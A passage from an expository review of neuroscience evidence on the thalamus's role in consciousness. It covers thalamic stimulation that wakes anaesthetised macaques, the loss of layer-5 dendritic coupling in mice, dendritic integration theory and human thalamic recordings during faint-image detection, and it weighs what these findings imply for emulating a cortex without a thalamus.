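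Bastos and colleagues succeeded at 180 pulses per second, so a stand-in for the thalamus probably would not have to run at 50. Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues (2022), in *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, woke two macaques from propofol anaesthesia at 130 pulses per second. Both teams used larger electrode contacts than Redinbaugh and colleagues. Larger contacts excite more tissue, so the best rate probably depends on the electrode.

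The rate of stimulation still matters. According to the review *Thalamus and consciousness*, stimulating the central lateral nucleus of an awake primate at certain frequencies produced lapses resembling absence seizures, in which a person briefly stops responding. In *Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues (2022) say that thalamic stimulation can raise or lower consciousness, depending on the target and settings. A badly chosen substitute for the thalamic signal could therefore do harm that omitting the signal would not.

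The effect also depends on which part of the thalamus is stimulated. Tasserie and colleagues compared the central thalamus with the ventrolateral nucleus, which is mainly involved in movement, using different contacts on the same electrode. On their scale of 0 to 11, the monkeys scored 11 awake and 0 under propofol. Stimulating the central thalamus raised the score to 3 at 3 volts and to 9 at 5 volts, and at the higher voltage the animals opened their eyes and moved spontaneously. Stimulating the ventrolateral nucleus left the score at 0 at both voltages.

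It is less clear which central nucleus is responsible. Tasserie and colleagues' central contact was in the centromedian nucleus in both monkeys, but Redinbaugh and colleagues had found that nucleus less effective than the central lateral nucleus. Tasserie's team estimated that the stronger current also spread into the mediodorsal nucleus. The experiments implicate a region a few millimetres across that contains several nuclei with different connections to the cortex.

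A later experiment confirmed the basic effect but found that it depended on brain state. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *State‐specific Regulation of Electrical Stimulation in the Intralaminar Thalamus of Macaque Monkeys*, stimulated the centromedian-parafascicular complex of two macaques under propofol. While the EEG showed slow waves, stimulation made the monkeys blink or open their eyes and move their mouths, and it restored faster rhythms in their EEG.

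Zhang and colleagues then deepened the anaesthesia until the EEG was flat. In 50 further blocks of stimulation, neither the monkeys' behaviour nor their EEG changed. Redinbaugh and colleagues had also failed to wake their animals at the highest doses. Simple stimulation seems to work only when the brain can still respond to it, though these results do not show whether the thalamus or the cortex stops responding first. Anyone emulating a cortex would have to make the model responsive before a substitute for the thalamus could be expected to help.

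Tasserie's and Zhang's teams both used functional MRI, which estimates neural activity from changes in blood oxygen. Stimulating the central thalamus raised the signal across much of the frontal, parietal and cingulate cortex in Tasserie's monkeys, but lowered it in many of the same regions in Zhang's. In both experiments, activity in different cortical areas became more closely correlated. A substitute for the thalamus that only raised overall cortical activity might therefore be inadequate, because what matters could be how cortical areas interact.

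### A response to unexpected sound sequences

Opening the eyes is weak evidence of awareness, so Tasserie and colleagues also looked for a marker of conscious processing. They played sequences of five short tones, and in some sequences the fifth differed in pitch from the first four. The auditory system can register such a change even in an unconscious subject.

The harder part of the test concerns whole sequences. If nearly every sequence ends with a different tone, five identical tones are unexpected, even though nothing changes within the sequence. The team played 24 sequences in a row. The first four established a pattern, and four of the remaining 20 broke it. The brain has to track the pattern over many seconds to register the break. Earlier experiments found that such breaks activate a widespread network in awake people and monkeys, and that anaesthesia disrupts or abolishes this response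 in monkeys.

With strong central stimulation, broken patterns again activated prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex. No region's response differed significantly from that in awake monkeys, but the waking data came from three other animals, and a comparison this small could easily miss a difference.

The team found a similar change in the monkeys' spontaneous activity. They sorted the patterns of correlation between cortical areas into seven recurring types. Awake monkeys showed all seven about equally often, while anaesthetised monkeys most of the time showed the one that most resembled the brain's anatomical wiring. Stimulating the central thalamus restored the variety, but stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus did not.

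Tasserie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run the sound test during ventrolateral stimulation, and *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* also notes this gap. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the response to broken patterns returned because the monkeys woke or because strong current anywhere in the thalamus helps the cortex process sound. The monkeys were also under a muscle relaxant in the scanner, so the team scored their behaviour at other times. Even so, the sound test is the best evidence from these experiments that stimulation restored more than arousal.

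### What a fixed pulse train could replace

A stimulator's identical pulses carry no information about the world. If they can still wake an anaesthetised monkey, perhaps its cortex lacked only a general drive, and a stand-in for the thalamus could be almost as simple as the stimulator. This would favour the view that the thalamus, or at least its central part, is an enabling condition for consciousness rather than a constituent of it.

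Modellers already simplify stimulation in this way. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* describes a computer model of the macaque brain that represents the stimulator as a threefold increase in external input to the central thalamus, without individual pulses. The model does include a thalamus, with connections to the cortex based on those of real macaques.

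The monkeys also had a thalamus, which is the main weakness of the argument, as it is with patients. The current added an input to the thalamus but did not replace its output, which may still have depended on signals from the cortex. The sensory relays also kept working, since a monkey that blinks at a puff of air or registers an odd sequence of tones is receiving detailed information by the usual routes. The experiments therefore support using a crude signal in place of the brainstem's arousal systems to drive an emulated thalamus. They give much less support for sending a crude signal straight to the cortex.

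A more direct test would be to silence the central thalamus and deliver fixed pulses to the ends of its fibres in the cortex. Redinbaugh and colleagues took a step in this direction by stimulating the cortex, which did not wake the macaques. But they stimulated only one area at a time, and the central lateral nucleus projects to the upper and deep layers of many areas. Their result is evidence against a thalamic substitute that sends input to a single area, but provides little evidence about one that reproduces all of the nucleus's connections.

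The pulses may not have acted mainly on thalamic cells. Tasserie and colleagues think that the current also excited nerve fibres directly, sending impulses forward to the cortex and backward along fibres that come from it. If these direct effects woke the monkeys, a simple stand-in for the thalamus is more likely to work, because the cortex would have been responding to a nearly fixed signal that thalamic cells did little to shape.

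*Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* describes how the intralaminar nuclei also receive input from the brainstem's arousal system and send output to the striatum. An electrode may excite either pathway. Tasserie and colleagues' scans showed increased activity in the midbrain, the hypothalamus and part of the basal forebrain, regions whose arousing transmitters can bypass the thalamus. Redinbaugh and colleagues cite an experiment in which acetylcholine-like stimulation of the frontal cortex was enough to wake anaesthetised rodents. If the pulses worked partly by releasing such transmitters, an emulation with a substitute for the thalamus but no model of those transmitters' effects could remain in something like anaesthesia.

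Redinbaugh and colleagues doubt that the striatum explains their result. The centromedian nucleus has stronger connections to the striatum than the central lateral nucleus does, yet stimulating the centromedian was less effective at waking their monkeys. Tasserie's and Zhang's teams later woke monkeys with electrodes in the centromedian nucleus, which weakens this argument.

The scoring also limits the argument, because a monkey in Karen Ann Quinlan's condition, awake but with no sign of awareness, could have scored fairly well on any of the three arousal scales. An uninjured monkey that opens its eyes and reaches out is more likely to be conscious than Quinlan was, since its cortex and thalamus are intact. That reasoning does not apply to an emulation without a thalamus.

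## Layer-5 neurons in anaesthetised mice and dendritic integration theory

Electrically stimulating the thalamus can wake an anaesthetised macaque, but the macaque experiments do not show how thalamic signals affect individual cortical neurons. Work on mice and rats suggests that signals from the higher-order thalamus control whether a layer-5 pyramidal neuron can combine the inputs to its two sets of dendrites. Under anaesthesia, the neuron loses this ability. According to dendritic integration theory, the ability is essential to consciousness, which would be a specific reason to think that a conscious cortex needs a thalamus.

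### How a layer-5 neuron combines its inputs

The dendrites near the cell body mainly receive feedforward input from lower cortical areas and, in sensory cortex, from the relay nuclei of the thalamus. The far end of the apical dendrite, in layer 1, mainly receives feedback from higher cortical areas and from the higher-order thalamus. When a mouse's whisker touches something, for example, the feedforward input carries the touch, while the feedback might carry what the mouse expected. According to *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* (Suzuki and Aru, 2025), fibres from the thalamus end in the upper half of layer 1 and fibres from other cortical areas end in the lower half.

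If enough input arrives near the cell body at once, the cell fires an impulse, which travels down its output fibre to other neurons. Feedback input to layer 1 arrives several tenths of a millimetre away, and voltage changes fade as they spread along a dendrite. If dendrites were only passive cables, this feedback would hardly affect when the cell fires.

However, dendrites can amplify their input. When many synapses on one thin branch are active together, glutamate receptors called NMDA receptors let in extra charge and produce a local jump in voltage, an NMDA spike. One NMDA spike cannot reliably make the cell fire, but NMDA spikes on several branches add up near the point where the apical dendrite first divides. This region has many calcium channels. Once the voltage there is high enough, the channels open and set off a calcium spike, which is strong enough to reach the cell body and make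 it fire a burst of impulses.

In 1999, the neuroscientist Matthew Larkum and two colleagues reported that input near the cell body makes a calcium spike easier to trigger. An impulse spreads back up the apical dendrite as well as down the output fibre, and it raises the voltage in the calcium zone. If feedback reaches layer 1 at about the same moment, the two can trigger a calcium spike that neither could trigger alone. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann followed this up in *Dendritic mechanisms underlying the coupling of the dendritic with the axonal action potential initiation zone*, recording simultaneously from the apical dendrite and the cell body of adult rat neurons.

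A burst therefore signals, roughly, that the cell's sensory input and its feedback agree. Bursts also have larger effects than single impulses. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, cite evidence that a neuron's firing is more likely to contribute to learning and behaviour when it comes in bursts.

### A worked example

Shai, Anastassiou and colleagues recorded from layer-5 neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice and built a detailed computer model of the cell. In the model, the two inputs controlled how fast the cell fired, which let it detect when they coincided. Inhibiting the calcium channels in the dendrites changed this. A much cruder version of the rule, with invented numbers, is enough to show what happens when the apical dendrite loses contact with the cell body.

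Let B be the input near the cell body and A the input to the apical dendrite. The cell fires one ordinary impulse if B is at least 10. Write s = 1 if it does and s = 0 if it does not. An impulse adds 6 to the voltage in the apical dendrite, so a calcium spike occurs (c = 1) if A + 6s is at least 12, and otherwise c = 0. Finally, let g stand for a gate between the apical dendrite and the cell body, with g = 1 when it is open and g = 0 when it is closed. A calcium spike that gets through the gate adds two impulses:

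impulses = s + 2 × g × c

| Input to the cell | B | A | Impulses, gate open | Impulses, gate closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward only | 12 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate feedback only | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Feedforward and moderate feedback | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Strong feedback only | 0 | 15 | 2 | 0 |

With both inputs present, the apical total is 8 + 6 = 14, enough for a calcium spike, and with the gate open the cell fires three impulses instead of one. Closing the gate removes the extra two impulses but makes no difference when the only input is feedforward. An experimenter who measured only the cell's response to a touch might conclude that it was working normally, although feedback could no longer affect it.

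In real cells, thresholds vary from moment to moment, and the gate could be partly open, with g between 0 and 1. In dendritic integration theory, apical coupling is the open state, in which input to the apical dendrite can change the cell body's firing.

### Loss of apical coupling under anaesthesia

A closed gate could explain the old puzzle of why anaesthetised animals are unconscious. Their sensory cortex still responds to sounds and touches, and many of their cortical neurons fire fairly normally.

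In 2020 Mototaka Suzuki and Larkum tested whether signals in the apical dendrites of mice still reach the cell body under anaesthesia. They used optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light. With a small custom-built optical probe, they lit only the far ends of the apical dendrites in layer 1 to imitate feedback. Electrodes at different depths recorded how far the resulting signal travelled. This matches the last row of the table, where apical input is strong and nothing is added near the cell body.

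In awake mice, the light quickly made the cell bodies fire. Under anaesthesia, the signal faded on its way down the apical dendrite and produced few impulses or none. The result was the same with isoflurane, urethane and a ketamine–xylazine mixture. These drugs act in different ways, so the loss of coupling is unlikely to be a side effect of one of them.

Other recordings also show a change in the apical dendrites under anaesthesia. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* compares calcium signals in the dendrites and cell bodies of layer-5 neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an area at the back of the mouse brain. It reports that anaesthesia reduced the dendritic signal by more than the activity of the cell body would predict. That could happen simply because less feedback reaches the dendrites. Suzuki and Larkum, however, supplied the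 input themselves, so a shortage of feedback cannot explain their result.

They then looked for the mechanism by trying to uncouple the apical dendrite from the cell body in awake mice. Drugs that block metabotropic glutamate receptors did this, much as anaesthesia had. When a transmitter binds to these receptors, they start chemical reactions inside the cell rather than opening a channel directly, and these reactions can change how the dendrite responds to later input. Blocking one class of acetylcholine receptor also greatly weakened the coupling, but blocking noradrenaline receptors did not.

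The thalamus was a likely source of the glutamate. In mice, the posteromedial nucleus, a higher-order thalamic nucleus, sends fibres mostly to layers 1 and 5 of the cortical area that processes touch from the whiskers. When Suzuki and Larkum silenced this nucleus with muscimol, a drug that mimics the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, apical coupling broke down in awake mice. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) cites this result in its account of how anaesthetics disrupt these cells.

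Silencing a nucleus removes everything it sends to the cortex, so this last step alone does not identify which signal matters. Together with the receptor experiments, though, it suggests that thalamic fibres release glutamate onto the apical dendrites and that the glutamate's slow effect keeps the gate open.

The receptors may do this through a mechanism reported in the neighbouring layers 2 and 3. Brandalise (2025), in *Thalamocortical feedback selectively controls pyramidal neuron excitability*, reports that input from the higher-order thalamus, acting through the same family of glutamate receptors, can close potassium channels through which charge leaks out of a dendrite. With less leakage, voltage changes travel further and the cell becomes easier to excite. Other long-range inputs to these cells did not have this effect. If layer-5 neurons work the same way, extra excitation from another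 source may not replace what the thalamus provides.

Experiments on slices of brain tissue also suggest that the gate depends on signals from elsewhere. In one test on slices, urethane reduced the total size of the calcium spike by more than a third, while ketamine with xylazine increased it by about 80 per cent. Yet both treatments uncoupled the dendrites in living mice. A direct effect on the calcium spike therefore cannot explain the uncoupling in both cases, and a living brain under ketamine may have lost a signal that slices lack. The comparison is rough because drug concentrations in a slice may differ from those in a living brain.

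The mice were awake while the posteromedial nucleus was silent, so a mouse can evidently lose apical coupling in one area of the cortex and still be awake. The loss might still have removed touch from the animals' experience, but recordings from neurons cannot show whether it did.

### Synchrony in anaesthesia and sleep

*General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that several anaesthetics made layer-5 pyramidal neurons fire together across large distances in the mouse cortex. No other type of cortical cell did this consistently, including the cells that supply layer 5 with input. The synchrony appeared as the animals lost consciousness and disappeared as they recovered it. Activity in the cell bodies was synchronised with activity in the dendrites near them, but not with activity in the apical dendrites.

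Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, reports nine awake animals and eight for each anaesthetic. The mismatch in timing fits Suzuki and Larkum's result, and it appeared without artificial stimulation of the dendrites. But the synchrony may itself matter, because the cortex's output cells can carry less information if most of them fire at the same moments, whatever has happened to their dendrites.

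The apical dendrites of layer-5 neurons may also decouple from their cell bodies in natural sleep. Suzuki and Aru describe recordings made during sleep spindles, brief rhythmic waves that occur in non-REM sleep. The apical dendrites of layer-5 neurons followed the rhythm, but the cell bodies did not. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 did not show this difference. Suzuki and Aru suggest that apical decoupling may be common to sleep and anaesthesia, which would make it less likely to be specific to anaesthetic drugs. However, people woken from non-REM sleep sometimes report dreams, so the comparison would be stronger if researchers could separate dreaming from dreamless sleep in these recordings.

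### Touch detection and false alarms

Apical dendrites also seem to affect what an awake animal notices. In 2009 Masanori Murayama and Larkum used an optical fibre to record calcium signals from the apical dendrites of rats while blowing brief puffs of air at a hind limb. The signal was four times as strong in quiet, awake rats as in anaesthetised ones. When a rat moved its limb in response to the puff, the signal was 14 times as strong as under anaesthesia and lasted several seconds. Aru and colleagues suggest that the rats felt the puff only when they moved. Murayama and Larkum did not interpret their result that way, and the movement itself may have caused part of the long signal.

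Naoya Takahashi, Larkum and colleagues went further in 2016 by changing the activity of the dendrites. They trained mice to lick when they felt a faint whisker movement, and varied its strength around the mice's detection threshold. Calcium signals in the apical dendrites rose with the mice's success rate. Near that threshold, the signals also predicted whether a mouse would respond.

The team then altered dendritic activity with drugs and with light, which shifted the curve relating the strength of a movement to how often the mice responded. Extra activity in the apical dendrites improved detection but also caused false alarms, in which mice licked although nothing had touched the whisker. Aru and colleagues call it a "bold but highly plausible" interpretation that the mice experienced a touch that never happened, as people sometimes do when they strongly expect one.

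However, a lick does not prove that the mouse had an experience. These layer-5 neurons send output to the striatum, the brainstem and the spinal cord, which help produce movement. Stimulating their dendrites may have made the mice more willing to lick without making them feel anything. Greater willingness to lick would increase both correct responses and false alarms.

In further experiments published in 2020, Takahashi's team found that the link between dendrites and behaviour was largely confined to cells in the deeper part of layer 5, which project to the higher-order thalamus and other regions below the cortex. Cells in the upper part of the layer, which have more connections within the cortex, tracked the mice's responses less closely. Aru and colleagues take this as evidence that conscious perception depends on the loop through the thalamus. But one would expect the same result if the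 deeper cells mattered because they helped to start the lick.

A different task could help separate these explanations. Suppose mice had to lick on every trial unless they felt a touch. If stimulating the apical dendrites made them feel a touch, they would lick less often. If it only promoted licking, they would lick more.

### Dendritic integration theory

Jaan Aru, Suzuki and Larkum built these findings into dendritic integration theory, which they published in 2020. The theory grew out of older work on how diffuse signals from the thalamus might make the contents of the cortex conscious. The psychologist Talis Bachmann had contributed to that work since the 1980s.

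In the theory, cortical areas determine the contents of consciousness by exchanging signals. When layer-5 neurons are in the coupled state, their output reflects both feedforward input and feedback, and those in deep layer 5 send it to the higher-order thalamus. Thalamic cells then send signals to other parts of the cortex and back to the apical dendrites of the same neurons, which keeps those neurons coupled. The contents that take part in this loop are conscious. When the neurons are uncoupled, feedback no longer affects what they send to the thalamus, and the loop stops working even though the cortex is still active.

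The theory explains why the state and contents of consciousness go together. The thalamic signal that determines whether someone is conscious at all acts on the same neurons that help to represent a face or a taste. Consciousness depends on how the cortex's layer-5 neurons interact with the non-specific thalamus, the theory's term for cells that project to the upper and deep layers of the cortex. No particular cortical area is essential. The non-specific cells largely correspond to Jones's matrix, so Sherman and Usrey's doubts about that category apply here too.

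Aru and colleagues predict from this that any processing in the cortex that does not involve the non-specific thalamus, by way of layer-5 neurons, is unconscious. Signals that move forward through the upper layers of the cortex could still guide behaviour, but the animal would not be aware of them. Taken literally, the prediction would also rule out experience in a cortex-only emulation.

Parts of the loop certainly exist. Aru and colleagues cite an experiment in which layer-5 neurons in one touch area of the cortex activated a second area through the thalamus. Silencing the thalamic nucleus between them stopped the second area from responding. Guo, Yamawaki and colleagues (2018), in *Anterolateral Motor Cortex Connects with a Medial Subdivision of Ventromedial Thalamus*, traced a complete loop in mice. Fibres from the ventromedial nucleus excited the apical dendrites of deep layer-5 neurons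 that project back to the same nucleus.

The ventromedial nucleus is an interesting candidate for the theory because stimulating it can wake mice from non-REM sleep and anaesthesia. But Guo and colleagues studied it because this loop helps to maintain activity while an animal plans a movement. Evidence that the loop exists and keeps neurons active does not show that the animal is aware of the signals the loop carries.

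The theory also offers an explanation of backward masking, in which a second image, shown 50 to 70 milliseconds after the first, can keep people from seeing the first. The first image activates layer-5 neurons and starts the loop. By the time the thalamic signal returns to the apical dendrites, the second image has reached the cortex, so the signal helps the cortex process that image instead. The theory likewise predicts that we cannot consciously tell apart events that follow each other faster than signals can travel around the loop. This account is reasonable, but signals also need time to travel back and forth between cortical areas, so masking does not show that the loop has to pass through the thalamus.

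### A change of emphasis

In 2020, proponents of the theory argued that the thalamus is part of the mechanism, rather than merely an enabling condition, because it controls which contents enter consciousness. In 2025, Suzuki and Aru gave the cortex a larger role. They identified the switch with the metabotropic receptors on the apical dendrites, and suggested that all subcortical structures that affect consciousness may do so by acting on cortical mechanisms such as this one.

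They note that stimulating the thalamus only partly restored consciousness in patients and monkeys, and infer that thalamic stimulation is not enough by itself. They write that "future studies may determine" whether the central thalamus promotes consciousness by coupling layer-5 neurons. This caution is appropriate because Suzuki and Larkum silenced the posteromedial nucleus, while Redinbaugh's, Tasserie's and Zhang's teams stimulated other nuclei in macaques and did not measure apical coupling.

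If consciousness consists in activity that passes around the whole loop, the thalamus is a constituent of it. If consciousness instead depends on the coupled state of cortical neurons, and thalamic glutamate is one of several causes of that state, the thalamus looks more like an enabling condition. A builder could then imitate its effect by changing the properties of the dendrites in every model neuron, without sending them any signal. Suzuki and Larkum's experiments do not show which version is right, because silencing the nucleus both broke the loop and removed the glutamate. An informative experiment would silence the nucleus and activate the receptors artificially, to see whether coupling returned and whether the mouse could still detect a touch.

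Suzuki and Aru acknowledge evidence against giving the cortex such a central role. Cats and rats that have lost the cortex behave in most ways like intact animals, and surgeons have removed large parts of the cortex from people with epilepsy without making them unconscious. Suzuki and Aru set this debate aside because at least some kinds of consciousness probably involve the cortex or its loops with the thalamus. They also point out that several rival theories could use apical coupling as a mechanism, because they also rely on feedback. The loss of coupling under anaesthesia therefore doesn't favour dendritic integration theory over those rivals.

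### Apical amplification

Apical amplification theory is a more modest account of the same neuron. In this theory, feedback to the apical dendrite strengthens the cell's existing response to feedforward input, like turning up the volume on one voice in a recording of many people talking. The feedback affects how strongly the cell signals something but does not contribute directly to what it signals. Phillips (2018) applied the theory to anaesthesia with Bachmann and another colleague.

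As Kordas explains, arousal and feedback together select which signals get this boost, and anaesthetics may disrupt consciousness by stopping the selection even if the neurons can still fire. Apical amplification theory and dendritic integration theory agree about much of the physiology, but dendritic integration theory adds that the strengthened activity must join a loop with the higher-order thalamus. In apical amplification theory, the thalamus matters because it helps regulate the boost, as do acetylcholine and other transmitters.

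The false alarms in Takahashi's experiment are a problem for the simplest version of apical amplification. If the apical dendrite only strengthened responses to feedforward input, stimulating it when no whisker had moved should have done nothing. But layer-5 neurons in awake animals always receive some background input, and the stimulation may have strengthened the response to that input. Dreams are harder to explain, since the dreamer sees and hears things with little sensory input. Aru and other colleagues have suggested that in dreams the apical dendrites can drive the cell largely by themselves, which amounts to the last row of the table with the gate open.

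### Is the gate global or local?

It is not yet clear whether the thalamus opens the gate across the whole cortex at once or only in parts of it. A global gate would open on waking and close in deep sleep, and could explain only the state of consciousness. A local gate could also help determine the contents of consciousness, for example by letting feedback affect the neurons that respond to one place in the visual field.

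Whether the gate is global or local affects how simple a substitute for the thalamus could be. A global gate needs a single setting that changes slowly, while a local gate would need separate signals for many parts of the cortex and a mechanism to determine from moment to moment where to open.

Suzuki and Larkum's experiment supports some degree of local control. Silencing one thalamic nucleus uncoupled the dendrites of layer-5 neurons from their cell bodies in the area the nucleus supplies, while the mice stayed awake. Different nuclei could therefore control this coupling in different regions. The experiment does not show whether a nucleus can act on one small column of cortex without affecting its neighbours, which control of individual contents of consciousness would probably require.

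The gate also seems to affect only some cell types. The thalamic input that Brandalise studied made some neurons in layers 2 and 3 more excitable, but not others with slender apical dendrites. A signal that affected every pyramidal neuron in the same way would not reproduce this difference.

On the other hand, apical dendrites appear to be active in nearly all layer-5 neurons when a mouse is awake. Calcium imaging in the primary visual cortex of mice on a treadmill detected activity in the apical dendrite in 156 of 157 neurons, and in every neuron whose cell body was active. If the gate opened only for selected contents, one might expect some neurons to have an active cell body but an inactive apical dendrite. The evidence is weak, though, because impulses also travel from the cell body up into the dendrite, so the activity detected there may have started in the cell body.

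Layer-5 neurons in the mouse's secondary visual cortex have less excitable dendrites than those in the primary visual cortex and are less likely to fire in bursts, apparently because their apical dendrites are shorter. Even a thalamic signal that reached the whole cortex would therefore affect some areas differently from others.

### Sensory relays that reach the calcium zone

Dendritic integration theory depends on relay nuclei supplying the contents and the non-specific thalamus controlling the gate. In *Thalamus gates active dendritic computations in cortex during sensory processing*, Narayanan, Guest and colleagues (2021) found that these roles overlap. In the rat's whisker cortex, the fibres that carry touch signals to layer 4 also make many contacts with deep layer-5 neurons, in the part of the apical dendrite where calcium spikes begin. A touch signal arriving there can enable feedback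 from further up the dendrite to produce a burst that the feedback might not have produced otherwise.

A core thalamic cell may therefore both supply the content and help to open the gate. This need not contradict Suzuki and Larkum, since their mice lost apical coupling when only the posteromedial nucleus was silent. Perhaps the higher-order thalamus sets background conditions over seconds or longer, while the sensory relay determines which neurons produce a calcium spike at a given moment. In that case, a model that connected its sensory input only to layer 4 would leave out part of the mechanism, even if it reproduced the higher-order thalamus perfectly.

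### Bursts without the apical dendrite

Much of what researchers know about calcium spikes comes from slices of brain tissue. A slice is much less active than a living cortex, so the apical dendrite might matter less in an awake animal than the 1999 experiments suggest. In the doctoral thesis *Top-down and bottom-up interactions for cortical bursting*, Tang (2025) tested this in the primary visual cortex of awake mice.

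Tang showed the mice small patches of stripes in the part of the visual field to which each neuron responded. These patches mainly produce feedforward input. He also showed inverse images, in which stripes filled the surroundings and left that part blank, so that the neuron's response depended on feedback from other areas. If apical input causes bursts, the inverse images should have produced more of them, but they did not in 178 neurons from seven mice. The largest share of bursts came within 150 milliseconds after an ordinary patch appeared.

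He then inhibited the apical dendrites in two ways. First, he made some of the layer-5 neurons sensitive to a light that inhibits them, and shone the light from the surface of the brain so that it mostly affected the upper layers. In 40 neurons from four mice, the strongest light reduced firing by 40 per cent but left the share of impulses that came in bursts unchanged. Second, he activated inhibitory cells in layer 1 that act on the apical dendrites. In 134 neurons from three mice, this lowered that share by only about 20 per cent, and overall firing fell by a similar amount.

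Most bursts in these animals therefore did not need the apical dendrite, and strong input near the cell body was probably enough to cause them. This means bursts may not be a reliable sign of apical coupling, or of consciousness. An emulated cortex could produce many bursts for reasons unrelated to feedback or the thalamus.

The result is weaker evidence against the central claim of dendritic integration theory, that apical input must be able to influence the cell's output. Suzuki and Larkum showed that strong artificial input can do so in awake mice, which is compatible with Tang's finding that natural input contributes little to bursting while a mouse passively looks at stripes. Tang allows that the apical dendrites might matter more when an animal is learning or combining information from several senses. His electrodes may also have missed impulses during the longest calcium events, when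 the voltage in the cell body stays so high that normal impulses become hard to detect.

The two-compartment picture may need revising for other cells too. Voltage imaging of layer-2 and layer-3 neurons in awake and anaesthetised mice found that voltage mostly rises and falls together across the dendrites, with only weak signs that single branches act as separate compartments. These cells are shorter than layer-5 neurons, so the finding may not apply to layer 5.

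### What anaesthetics leave intact

Anaesthetics do more than close the gate. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* attributes part of sevoflurane's effect to potassium channels in the layer-5 neurons themselves. If a drug can suppress these cells directly, feedback might be lost under anaesthesia even with a working thalamus.

Ketamine raises a more serious difficulty for the theory. Kordas recounts that volunteers left unresponsive by ketamine later reported vivid experiences, unlike those given propofol or xenon. The ketamine volunteers' brains also gave complex responses to stimulation, as in waking or REM sleep. Yet ketamine with xylazine abolished apical coupling in Suzuki and Larkum's mice. If ketamine has the same effect on human neurons, people can have rich experiences without the coupling that the theory requires.

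There are several ways to avoid that conclusion. Xylazine is a sedative and may have contributed to the loss of coupling in mice. The mice may also have been more deeply anaesthetised than the volunteers, and Kordas notes that higher doses of ketamine also make brain activity slower and less complex. Nobody can yet measure apical coupling in a person who can describe the experience afterwards. A fair test of the theory would be to give mice ketamine alone, at doses comparable to those that cause vivid experiences in people.

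A study of 160 healthy men, which Kordas also reviews, suggests that thalamic activity may track connectedness, meaning awareness of one's surroundings, rather than consciousness. A dreamer, for example, is conscious but disconnected. Metabolism in the thalamus differed between the connected and disconnected states under propofol, sevoflurane and dexmedetomidine (another sedative), but not under a form of ketamine. For the first three drugs, low thalamic activity may therefore have indicated only that the men were unaware of their surroundings, and some of them could have been dreaming.

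## Thalamic recordings while people detect a faint image

Even someone who is awake and aware misses much of what reaches their eyes. If the thalamus only keeps people awake, its activity should be about the same whether or not they notice a particular image, but if it also helps determine what they notice, its activity should differ. Researchers can test this by showing people an image so faint that they see it on some trials and miss it on others.

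The thalamus is hard to measure during such a task because scalp electrodes barely register deep structures and functional MRI is too slow to time a response that begins within a fraction of a second. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Zepeng Fang, Yuanyuan Dang and colleagues avoided both problems by using thin electrodes that surgeons had placed in the brains of five men whose severe headaches drugs did not relieve. The electrodes recorded simultaneously from several thalamic nuclei and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

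### The task

The men apparently did the same task as six other patients in *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness* (Fang, Dang and colleagues, 2024). A small striped patch, or grating, appears for 50 milliseconds to one side of the point where the participant is looking. On 70 per cent of trials, a computer keeps the grating's contrast close to the level at which the participant sees it about half the time. The grating is clearly visible on 10 per cent of trials and absent on the other 20 per cent.

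After another 600 milliseconds the central point turns red or green, and the participant answers by looking left or right. Someone who saw the grating looks right for green and left for red, and someone who missed it does the opposite. Participants cannot plan the eye movement before the colour appears, and they use both directions equally for "seen" and "not seen", so early differences in brain activity are unlikely to reflect preparation for a particular movement. Despite this awkward rule, the six patients in the 2024 study answered correctly on about 95 per cent of trials on which the grating was either obvious or absent.

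### Which region responded first

When the five men saw a faint grating, activity in the thalamus began to differ from activity on missed trials after about 200 milliseconds. According to Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness*, the differences were earliest and strongest in two intralaminar nuclei, the central medial and parafascicular, and in the medial part of the mediodorsal nucleus. The ventral nuclei also responded differently to seen and missed gratings, but Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, note that this effect was weaker, started later and appeared at fewer recording sites.

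The intralaminar and medial nuclei also responded earlier than the prefrontal cortex. To find out whether one region influenced the other, Fang's team analysed slow rhythms of 2 to 8 cycles per second. When participants saw the grating, the thalamic and prefrontal rhythms briefly synchronised, and the strength of faster prefrontal activity varied with the phase of the thalamic rhythm. The coupling was strongest with the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The analysis indicated that the influence ran from the thalamus to the cortex. Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* reprints the abstract, in which the team concludes that these thalamic nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

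The preprint, *Human intralaminar and medial thalamic nuclei transiently gate conscious perception*, gave these nuclei the "decisive" role, "rather than the commonly believed PFC" (the prefrontal cortex). The published abstract is more cautious and says that the interaction between the two regions "may play an essential role". That caution is justified because, in the 2024 study, prefrontal activity had also begun to distinguish seen from missed gratings at 200 to 300 milliseconds, so the thalamus cannot have done so much earlier.

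A bigger problem is that the study compared the thalamus with the prefrontal cortex, but the visual cortex may have responded before either. Saalmann (2014), in *Intralaminar and medial thalamic influence on cortical synchrony, information transmission and cognition*, explains that the intralaminar and medial nuclei receive little direct sensory input and mostly connect cortical areas with each other. Signals about the grating may therefore have reached these nuclei through the visual cortex. In one experiment that Stockart and colleagues review, higher visual areas responded differently to recognised and unrecognised images from about 150 milliseconds. That experiment used different images and hid them in a different way, so its timing is not directly comparable. Still, if the visual cortex sent a strong signal to both regions and the thalamus received it first, the thalamus would appear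 to lead even if it contributed nothing to the prefrontal response.

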